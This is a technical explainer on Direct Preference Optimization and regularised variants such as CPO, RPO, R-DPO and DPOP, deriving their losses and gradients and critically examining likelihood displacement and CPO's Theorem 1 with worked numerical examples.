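# Adding a supervised or regularising term to Direct Preference Optimization: CPO, RPO and R-DPO

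## What does DPO optimise, and where can a term be added?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge preferred one answer to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) reported in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that nine of the top ten models on a popular public ranking of open models had been trained with DPO.

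DPO has known side effects. It can make even the preferred answers less probable, and it tends to make models long-winded. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) and Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) add a term that keeps training the model to reproduce the preferred answer, while R-DPO adds a term for length. The possible effects of such a term depend on where it appears in the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

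### Preference pairs and likelihood

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Usually, a partly trained model writes both responses and a person picks one. The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, and people disagree about which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The theory therefore treats a preference as a probability.

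A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

This sum is the log-likelihood of the response. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.8, the log-likelihood is about −22, or a probability of two in ten billion. Long responses score lower simply because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

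Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the negative log-likelihood of given responses, −log π_θ(y | x), where π_θ is the policy (the model being trained) with parameters θ. SFT on the chosen responses is possible, but it does not use the rejected ones.

### From rewards to the DPO loss

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between preferences and numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

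p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

RLHF first fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the policy to earn high reward without straying far from a frozen reference model π_ref, usually the SFT checkpoint:

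maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard algorithm for this step, PPO (proximal policy optimization), is cumbersome. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, count four models in use during PPO training.

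Rafailov and colleagues got rid of the reward model and the reinforcement learning in four steps.

1. **Solve for the best policy.** For any given reward, the policy that maximises the objective is

   π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

π_r scales the reference probability of each response up or down according to its reward, then divides by Z(x), a sum over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This distribution maximises the objective, which for each prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the second term depends on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π_r.

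2. **Turn the formula round.** Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

   r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

3. **Insert this into the Bradley-Terry model.** Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every possible text. But both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs in both rewards and cancels in the difference.

4. **Fit the policy to the data.** Put the trainable π_θ in place of the unknown π_r, and look for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable:

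   L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The implicit reward of a response is β log(π_θ / π_ref), which is β times the change in its log-likelihood since the start of training. The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(m).

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, and training raises the chosen log-likelihood by 5 and lowers the rejected one by 5. The margin is then 1 and the loss is 0.31. The margin and loss would be the same if the chosen log-likelihood fell by 10 and the rejected one fell by 20.

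Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO optimises what RLHF optimises only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. With β at 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, the optimal policy shifts the log-odds by 10 towards the chosen response. If the reference model favoured the rejected response by 15, the optimal policy still favours it by 5.

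The argument is right up to this point, but its conclusion that the two methods then produce different policies is harder to accept. None of the four steps assumes that the optimal policy ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Given Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods arrive at the same policy, including its wrong orderings. The argument does establish the narrower but useful point that a low DPO loss does not guarantee that the model is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one, because DPO measures progress relative to the reference model.

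### The gradient, and what "offline" means

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which for a single pair is

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−m) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

Inside the brackets are a push up on the chosen response and a push down on the rejected one. In front stands a weight, β·σ(−m), which both pushes share. With β at 0.1 the weight is 0.05 at the start. It climbs towards 0.1 for pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly and fades towards zero for pairs with a wide positive margin. The weight matters in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. (An appendix to their paper prints the formula with the sign inside σ reversed, which would give the most weight to pairs already in the right order. The main text is correct, and the line-by-line derivation that Lambert gives in *Lecture 6*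 of a course on RLHF agrees with it.)

PPO draws fresh responses from the policy as it changes. DPO is offline: the pairs are fixed in advance, and the loss depends only on the probabilities of those responses, so very different policies can have the same loss. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for a closely related loss. There are three actions, and the data compare only the first two, each of which wins half the time. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimises the loss, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the action that was never compared. DPO likewise does not directly penalise moving probability to responses outside the data, so a chosen response can lose probability while the loss improves.

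The original DPO method includes one supervised safeguard, for cases where the model that generated the response pairs is unavailable. Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. But this happens before preference training, and nothing then prevents the probability of the chosen responses from falling.

### Outside the log-sigmoid or inside it

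One option is to add the supervised term to the finished loss, outside the log-sigmoid, with a weight λ:

L = L_DPO − λ · E[ log π_θ(y_w | x) ]

A training step on a pair now moves the parameters along

[ β σ(−m) + λ ] · ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − β σ(−m) · ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)

Plain DPO pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down with equal coefficients. Adding the SFT term makes the upward push larger, which changes the direction of the gradient step. As the margin m widens during training, β·σ(−m) shrinks toward zero while λ stays constant, so the relative imbalance grows and the method becomes close to ordinary SFT on well-separated pairs.

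With β at 0.1, a margin of 0 and λ at 1, the coefficients are 1.05 for the chosen response and 0.05 for the rejected one, a ratio of 21 to 1, if the supervised term sums the log-likelihood over tokens. If it uses the average per token instead, the coefficients for a 100-token response are 0.06 and 0.05. A reported λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention the code follows.

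The other option is to add an offset c to the margin, inside the log-sigmoid, so that the loss on a pair becomes −log σ(m + c). If c is a fixed number for each pair, the step is

β σ(−m − c) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

The bracket is the same as in plain DPO, and only the weight differs. R-DPO sets c = α(|y_w| − |y_l|), where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and α is a coefficient. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of σ(−0.5), or 0.38, instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the pair starts with 0.62. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each example.

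Reweighting changes the result of training over a whole dataset because some pairs count for more than others. Its effect on a single pair is much weaker. If a small DPO step would lower the probability of the chosen response, multiplying the step by a positive number cannot make it raise that probability. An offset is therefore a reasonable way to counter a bias that runs across the data, such as a preference for longer responses, but a poor way to protect a particular response.

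This holds only when the offset is constant. The main regulariser of Hejna and colleagues also sits inside the log-sigmoid, but it multiplies the log-likelihood of the rejected behaviour by a factor between 0 and 1. This weakens the push down on the rejected behaviour relative to the push up on the preferred one, which changes the direction of the gradient.

### Earlier losses with a supervised term

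Mixing a likelihood term into preference training predates DPO. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They added a weighted log-likelihood term on text from the original pretraining data, which greatly reduced these declines and barely affected what labellers preferred. That term protected general ability and did not involve chosen responses.

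RRHF, from April 2023, comes closer. It ranks several responses to a prompt by their average log-likelihood per token and adds an ordinary supervised loss on the best one, giving the two parts equal weight. In preliminary runs, Yuan and colleagues weighted the ranking part 10 or 100 times more heavily and got worse results.

A month later, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) combined a ranking loss with a supervised term weighted by λ. The ranking loss falls to zero once the chosen response's log-likelihood exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin. The supervised term, computed on a reference answer or on the best of the model's own samples, keeps the policy near its starting point without a second copy of the weights in memory.

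Their experiments on summarising Reddit posts suggest how much the rejected response contributes. A trained ranking model rated the SFT model's summaries above human-written ones 45% of the time. Further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone raised this to 52%, while the combined loss on the human-labelled pairs raised it to 83%. Some of that gain may come from length, since summaries from the combined loss averaged 41 words, against 31 for further fine-tuning. With the combined loss on these pairs, outputs kept getting longer during training despite the supervised term, which is early evidence that such a term does not prevent verbosity by itself.

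CPO took its supervised term from Hejna and colleagues, who worked on simulated robots. In their appendix, they minimise the preference loss over policies that stay within a small KL divergence of the behaviour in the data. Replacing that constraint with a penalty adds a log-likelihood term on the data, known in robotics as behaviour cloning. Their main method instead down-weights rejected behaviour, because that performed best. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used the behaviour-cloning variant for machine translation, applying the term to the preferred translations. The robot experiments are therefore weak support for using the behaviour-cloning term in language models.

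### Names that look alike

CPO also stands for the method that Yang and colleagues propose and for an older reinforcement-learning algorithm unrelated to preference pairs.

| Abbreviation | Full name | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Contrastive Preference Optimization (2024) | Drops the reference model from the DPO loss and adds a supervised term |
| CPO | Constrained Preference Optimization (2026) | Adds constraints to the RLHF objective so that its optimum favours the chosen response |
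| CPO | Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) | Reinforcement learning under limits on expected cost |
| CPL | Contrastive Preference Learning (2023) | Learns from preferences over sequences of actions, mainly in robot control |
| RPO | Regularized Preference Optimization (2024) | Adds a supervised term to DPO |
| RPO | Reward-aware Preference Optimization (2024) | Fits the margin to the gap between two reward scores |
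| RPO | Relative Preference Optimization (2024) | Compares responses across related prompts as well as within one |
| R-DPO | Length-regularised DPO (2024) | Adds a length difference inside the log-sigmoid |
| rDPO | Robust DPO (2024) | Corrects the DPO loss for wrongly labelled pairs |

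## Why can DPO make the preferred answer less likely?

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls even more. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −60, and training with β = 0.1 lowers these to −80 and −110. The implicit rewards are now 0.1 × (−30) = −3 and 0.1 × (−50) = −5. The margin has risen from 0 to 2 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127, but the chosen response is e^30 (about ten trillion) times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement".

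Adding the same number to both log-probabilities never changes the loss. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so raising that of the chosen response in this example can add at most 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the margin, while the rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Rethinking DPO*. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor 1/π_θ(y_l | x), which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. They conclude that updates become unbounded. This overstates the effect, because training changes the probabilities only through logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to any logit never exceeds 1 in size. But lowering the rejected response's probability can still produce any margin the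 loss rewards, whatever happens to the probability of the chosen one.

### Three responses and one comparison

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RPO, gives an example with no prompt and only three possible responses. The data consist of a single comparison, in which response a beat response b.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
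| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The policy that minimises the RPO loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because the reference model gives a and b the same probability, the DPO loss simplifies to log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β). It reaches its minimum of zero whenever π(b) = 0 and π(a) > 0. So a policy that gives the worst response half the probability can still minimise the DPO loss. The average true reward of that policy is 0.5, below the reference model's 0.675.

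A supervised term, −λ log π(a), removes this freedom, since the sum of the two losses is lowest only when π(a) = 1. That happens to be the best policy here, but training with the term makes the policy memorise a from a single comparison, and would do the same if c had a true reward of 2. How far π(a) = 1 overshoots the RLHF-optimal policy depends on β. With β at 0.1, the RLHF-optimal probability of a is 99%, so the overshoot is small. With β at 1, it is only 59%, with 36% for b and 5% for c.

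Cho and colleagues saw similar memorisation in a real model. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Plain DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. With a supervised term of weight 1, the probability of the chosen responses rose towards 100% and the policy moved far from the reference model. This is an extreme case, because 100 passes is far more than usual.

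### How one update lowers the chosen response

The loss permits the bad policy in the three-response table, but training does not necessarily lead to it. If a, b and c each have their own logit, a DPO step raises the logit of a, lowers that of b by the same amount and leaves that of c unchanged. Starting from the reference model, the probability of a rises towards 1 and that of c shrinks, so gradient descent never reaches the bad policy.

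Responses in a language model share parameters, however, so a push on one moves others. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out what a single small step does. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

chosen: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

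The product g_w · g_l measures how much a gradient step on one response changes the log-probability of the other. The chosen response becomes less likely when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer. For example, if the chosen and rejected gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, the product is 1.6. The chosen log-probability then changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4, so both fall while the gap widens. If the rejected gradient is shorter, a small step always makes the chosen response more likely.

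In a run with a small Qwen model, Jian and colleagues found that the log-probability of the chosen answer rose slowly at first and then fell, and that the first expression above also changed sign. This is probably because unlikely tokens have larger gradients, and DPO keeps making the rejected tokens less likely.

They also state that the chosen response's probability never drops by more than the rejected one's. This holds for log-probabilities but can fail for raw probabilities. In the numerical example, a chosen response that starts at 1% loses far more probability than a rejected one that starts at 0.001%, because it starts with more.

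In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) identified pairs that differ in only a few tokens as the worst case. For example, a correct worked solution to a sum might be paired with a copy that has one wrong digit. Up to that digit, the tokens and their contexts are identical, so the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one cancel exactly. At the digit, DPO makes the right token more likely and the wrong one less likely, as intended.

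The problem arises at the tokens after the digit where the two solutions differ. Suppose the next word is the same in both solutions, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after the right digit and 0.6 after the wrong one. The push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so the chosen solution pushes the word up by 0.1 and the rejected solution pushes it down by 0.4. The model represents the two contexts almost identically, so both pushes act on nearly the same parameters, and the net effect is about −0.3. The chosen solution gains probability at the digit but loses a little at each later token, and there may be hundreds of them.

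The two responses in a pair can also be close in quality. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives an example in which the chosen response scores 0.95 out of 1 and the rejected one 0.91. DPO uses only the label showing which response was preferred, so it treats this pair the same as one whose rejected response is useless. Lan reweights the rejected response using prior knowledge of the rewards.

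### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so if the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) finds that the probability goes mainly to whatever output was already most likely, which it calls the squeezing effect.

This follows from the softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability also raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them gets the largest increase. The table below shows the calculation for four tokens and a step of size 1.

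| Token | Before | After a push down on D | After a push down on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D lowers its probability by 4 percentage points, but A gains 11, because B and C lose probability as well. Pushing down the most likely token makes all the others more likely. The first case matters for DPO because its rejected responses often come from people or other models, and the policy would rarely write them itself. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason why DPO tends to work better on responses sampled from the policy.

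The table shows the effect of a push down without the matching push up. When the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, the equal push up on the chosen token cancels the boost that the push down gives to the other logits, as it did for response c. After the two responses diverge, each continues from its own context, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely, including paraphrases of the chosen one. But the combined log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. SFT had earlier raised the log-probability of the chosen responses from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens may not form a good answer, and a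 model that concentrates on them may start repeating itself.

Jian and colleagues give a cleaner illustration with a single question, 11 × 12. They trained a model on correct and incorrect answers sampled from it, but left its most likely response out of the data. Both the correct answers and the omitted response became more likely.

Other work also attributes the drop in the preferred answer's likelihood to the push against the rejected response, but differs on when that push does damage. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes the damage to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The DPO weight on such pairs should shrink, but often not by enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the effect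 to directions in logit space along which the loss curves sharply.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, question whether an effect derived for one update describes a whole training run. They took the responses that a fully trained DPO model wrote to held-out prompts, then computed whether the push up and the push down at earlier checkpoints each made those responses more likely. On prompts resembling the training data, most of the increase in likelihood came from the push up, and the push down had no clear effect. On prompts from another dataset, the push down made the final responses less likely early in training and more likely later. Squeezing is therefore well supported for single updates, but it is less certain that it explains the outcome of a full DPO run.

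Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the responses DPO pushes down are no longer improbable. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a 47% win rate against the usual procedure. After four passes of DPO, its win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

### DPOP: a penalty below the reference probability

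Pal and colleagues proposed a more direct fix, DPO-Positive (DPOP). It subtracts a penalty from the margin, but only if the chosen response has dropped below its reference probability:

L_DPOP = −E[ log σ( m − κ · max(0, −r_w) ) ]

Here r_w is the implicit reward of the chosen response and κ is the weight of the penalty. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) gives the range of weights in Pal and colleagues' work as 5 to 500. (A different method with the same abbreviation appears in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026). It penalises a generated response and has no special protection for the chosen one.)

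In the opening example, r_w was −3 and the margin was 2. With κ = 5, the penalty is 15, which raises the loss from 0.127 to 13. The penalty is inside the log-sigmoid, but it changes with the policy, so it alters the direction of the update. While it is active, the push up on the chosen response is 1 + κ times as strong as the push down on the rejected one (six times here).

DPOP's protection has two gaps. First, when the chosen response is at or above its reference probability, DPOP is the same as DPO, so it adds nothing to raise that probability further. In the three-response example, a policy with probabilities 0.45, 0 and 0.55 has a DPOP loss of zero. Second, a large enough fall in the rejected response can outweigh the penalty. With the chosen response at −80 and κ at 5, the margin after the penalty still reaches 2 if the rejected response drops to −260. Cho and colleagues observed the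 first gap when they trained a tiny network on four prompts with four responses each. For one prompt, DPOP held the chosen response at about its reference probability while a response outside the comparison gained probability.

They also compared DPOP with other methods on larger models. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Scores are percentages.

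| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with the average of its current and reference values. This average cannot fall below half the reference value, so with β at 0.1 the rejected response can add at most 0.07 to the margin. The rest has to come from the chosen response.

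The differences are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 26% has a sampling error of about two points. Cho and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. DPOP's advantage over DPO on the small model is within that error, and it disappears on the larger model.

### A lower loss with the wrong order

Likelihood displacement concerns only the chosen response. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues examined the other failure, in which the loss is low but the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that raise the log-odds of chosen against rejected above the reference model's but leave them below zero.

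The DPO gradient points out of this region, but its weight shrinks as the policy approaches the boundary. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 15 in log-odds, the policy reaches the boundary at a margin of 1.5, where the weight is still more than a third of its starting value. With a gap of 47, it reaches the boundary at a margin of 4.7, where less than 2% of the starting weight remains. So a policy can get stuck, but mainly on pairs with a large initial gap.

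Yang and colleagues report that for 45.5% of the pairs in their data, even the RLHF-optimal policy would favour the rejected response. This figure probably overstates the problem. The gaps in log-probability had a standard deviation of 47, and differences in length alone can produce gaps of that size, so a good long answer can rank below a poor short one without any misalignment. The reward differences also look too small. The reported average corresponds to a difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that judges prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time, so either the labels are nearly random or the scores are on the wrong scale.

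Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, subtracts a fixed amount from each pair's margin:

L = −E[ log σ( m − γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The offset keeps the weight high for longer but, like any constant offset, cannot prevent displacement of the chosen response. The formula is also hard to apply as printed. For a response with a log-probability of −50, 1/π_ref is about 5 × 10²¹. With the main experiments' γ of 0.25, almost every pair would then have the maximum weight throughout training. The code presumably rescales the probabilities, perhaps to an average per token.

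On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method had a win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO, after adjusting for the AI judge's bias toward long answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, it scored 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO. The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. DPO then scored 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and the constrained method 27.6%, though a newer judge was used, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. This experiment is better evidence for the theory than the 45.5% figure because it changes the reference model and measures the result.

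### When is a fall harmless?

Some fall is to be expected. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from an identity for responses sampled from the reference model:

E[ log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] = −KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ )

The right-hand side is negative whenever the two models differ. If the reference model was first fine-tuned on the chosen responses, its samples resemble those responses, so the chosen responses should lose likelihood on average. In a summarisation experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell after such fine-tuning. Without it, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

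A fall of this kind can be a sign of learning. If the reference model writes each of two answers half the time, and training shifts this to 90% for the better one and 10% for the worse, the average log-probability of the reference model's answers drops by 0.51. But an average fall of 30 would imply a KL divergence of 30, and so a drastically different model. The identity is about the average over fresh samples from the reference model, so a particular training response need not become less likely.

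The exact wording of a response usually doesn't matter. A model that gives a response a log-probability of −50 will almost never write it word for word, and the same is true at −80. If the probability has moved to equally good phrasings, users lose nothing, and they may even gain if the chosen response was only the better of two poor drafts. It may not have moved there, though, because Ren and Sutherland found that paraphrases of the chosen responses also lost probability, although more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones.

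A fall in the preferred answer's probability is more worrying when few answers are acceptable, as in mathematics, where researchers have measured it during reasoning training. It is most dangerous when the probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues study one such case, in which probability moves from refusing a harmful request to complying with it.

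## What does CPO change, and does its derivation hold?

Xu and colleagues developed Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) for machine translation. They wanted to bring ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, up to the level of GPT-4. ALMA had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and they doubted that more of it would help. This doubt, rather than DPO's falling likelihoods, was the original motivation for CPO.

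### The case against supervised fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues argue that SFT caps a model's quality at that of its reference translations, because it trains the model to reproduce them. They checked the quality of the references in FLORES-200, a set of human translations that also supplied some of ALMA's training data. They scored the human translations and ALMA's output with two models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, using only the source sentence and the translation. For translation out of English, KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's output above the human translation 42% of the time, and XCOMET did so 35% of the time. For translation into English, the figures were 73% and 60%.

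The figures for translation into English are weaker evidence than they appear. FLORES-200 consists of English sentences translated into other languages, so the English "reference" is the original. A scorer given only the Chinese version will mark the original down wherever the Chinese translator strayed from it. This seems to have happened in the example that Xu and colleagues chose to show a poor reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." GPT-4's version adds the helpful detail that the CEP is Haiti's electoral council, but it also repeats a mistake from the Chinese, in which Martelly, then the country's president, is selected for the council.

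The figures for translation out of English are enough to show that models can often beat human references. They also show that the quality of human translations is not a strict cap on SFT, because ALMA learned from human translations by SFT and still beat them in a good share of cases.

The other, stronger complaint is that SFT never teaches a model to reject a nearly right translation, such as one that leaves out a phrase. (Xu and colleagues write, presumably by a slip, that SFT cannot "prevent the model from rejecting mistakes", and the documentation for Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* repeats the sentence.) A small SFT step on the chosen response changes the rejected response's log-probability in proportion to g_w · g_l, the dot product of their gradients. This product is probably positive for two translations that differ by one phrase, so SFT makes the flawed version more likely too.

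Better references would address the first complaint without a new loss, but addressing the second requires rejected examples. Xu and colleagues therefore collected the human reference, a GPT-4 translation and an ALMA translation for each source sentence. They used the translation with the highest average score as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response, even if that translation was quite good.

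### The loss and its cost

DPO can train on such pairs, but Xu and colleagues object that it has to hold two models in memory, the policy and the reference, and run both. CPO drops the reference model and adds a supervised term:

L_CPO = −E[ log σ( β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x) ) ] − E[ log π_θ(y_w | x) ]

The first term, the preference term, is the DPO loss with a uniform reference, which gives every response the same probability. The two reference probabilities in a pair therefore cancel. The chip company Cerebras offers this loss as an option in its DPO code. The second term is the supervised term with λ = 1.

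Xu and colleagues say that DPO uses twice as much memory and computation per token as CPO, but the actual difference is usually smaller. Krastev, Hamar and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim that CPO halves both in *InPars+*, where they used CPO to train a model that writes search queries.

The doubled computation applies to the forward pass, in which a model calculates the probabilities of a response. Training also needs a backward pass to calculate the gradient, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, a DPO step takes about 4 (1 for the reference model and 3 for the policy) and a CPO step takes about 3, so CPO uses about a quarter less computation.

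Training in mixed precision with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages. A frozen 16-bit reference model adds 2 bytes per parameter.

DPO doesn't need to hold the policy and the reference model in memory at once. Its responses are fixed in advance, so the reference model can process the dataset before training, and only one number per response has to be stored. Xu and colleagues could have saved memory even more easily, because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their runs updated only 12 million parameters. A reference model would have shared all the frozen weights with the policy, so the extra storage would have been about 0.1% of the model.

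### Theorem 1

Replacing the reference model with a uniform one changes the loss, and Xu and colleagues offer a theorem to justify the change. They consider DPO with an ideal reference policy π_w that matches the distribution of the chosen responses exactly. They state in Theorem 1 that the DPO loss with this reference, plus a constant C, is never greater than CPO's preference term. Minimising the preference term would then lower an upper bound on this DPO loss.

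The preference term for one pair is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x) is β times the policy's log-probability gap.

1. **Assume that π_w gives the chosen response probability 1.** Its logarithm is 0, so only the rejected response's reference probability stays in the DPO loss. With q = π_w(y_l | x)^β, the loss is log(q + e^(−u)) − log q.

2. **Remove the part that training cannot change.** The reference is frozen, so log q is a constant. Adding C = log q leaves log(q + e^(−u)).

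3. **Use the fact that q is a power of a probability.** It is at most 1, so log(q + e^(−u)) ≤ log(1 + e^(−u)), which is the preference term.

The problem is in the proof's first step. If π_w gives the chosen response probability 1, every other response, including the rejected one, has probability 0. Then q is 0, the DPO loss is infinite and C is minus infinity, so their sum is undefined. The proof allows the rejected response any probability from 0 to 1, but the assumption fixes it at 0.

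One can try to rescue the theorem by letting q approach 0. The left-hand side then tends to −u, and the theorem becomes

−u ≤ log(1 + e^(−u))

This holds for every real number u, so it would still hold if the labels were random or the chosen and rejected responses were swapped.

The bound also becomes looser as training succeeds. When u is −5, so that the policy strongly favours the rejected response, the two sides are 5 and 5.007. When u is 5, they are −5 and 0.007. Minimising −u also keeps pushing every pair apart with the same force, whereas the preference term has little effect on a pair once it is well separated.

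The ideal reference causes a further problem. The RLHF-optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. If the reference puts all its probability on the chosen response, the optimal policy does the same, whatever the rewards are. The preferences then add nothing, and the target is the policy that SFT on the chosen responses would approach. This is an odd target for a method meant to overcome the limits of imitation, and it implies that a sentence has only one acceptable translation.

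### What can replace the theorem?

A version of the inequality does hold for ordinary references. Let r = (π_ref(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_w | x))^β. The DPO loss plus log r equals log(r + e^(−u)), which is at most log(1 + e^(−u)) whenever r ≤ 1. So the preference term is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant, for any pair where the reference gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. On pairs where the reference favours the rejected response, which are those the model has most to learn from, r is greater than 1 and the inequality reverses.

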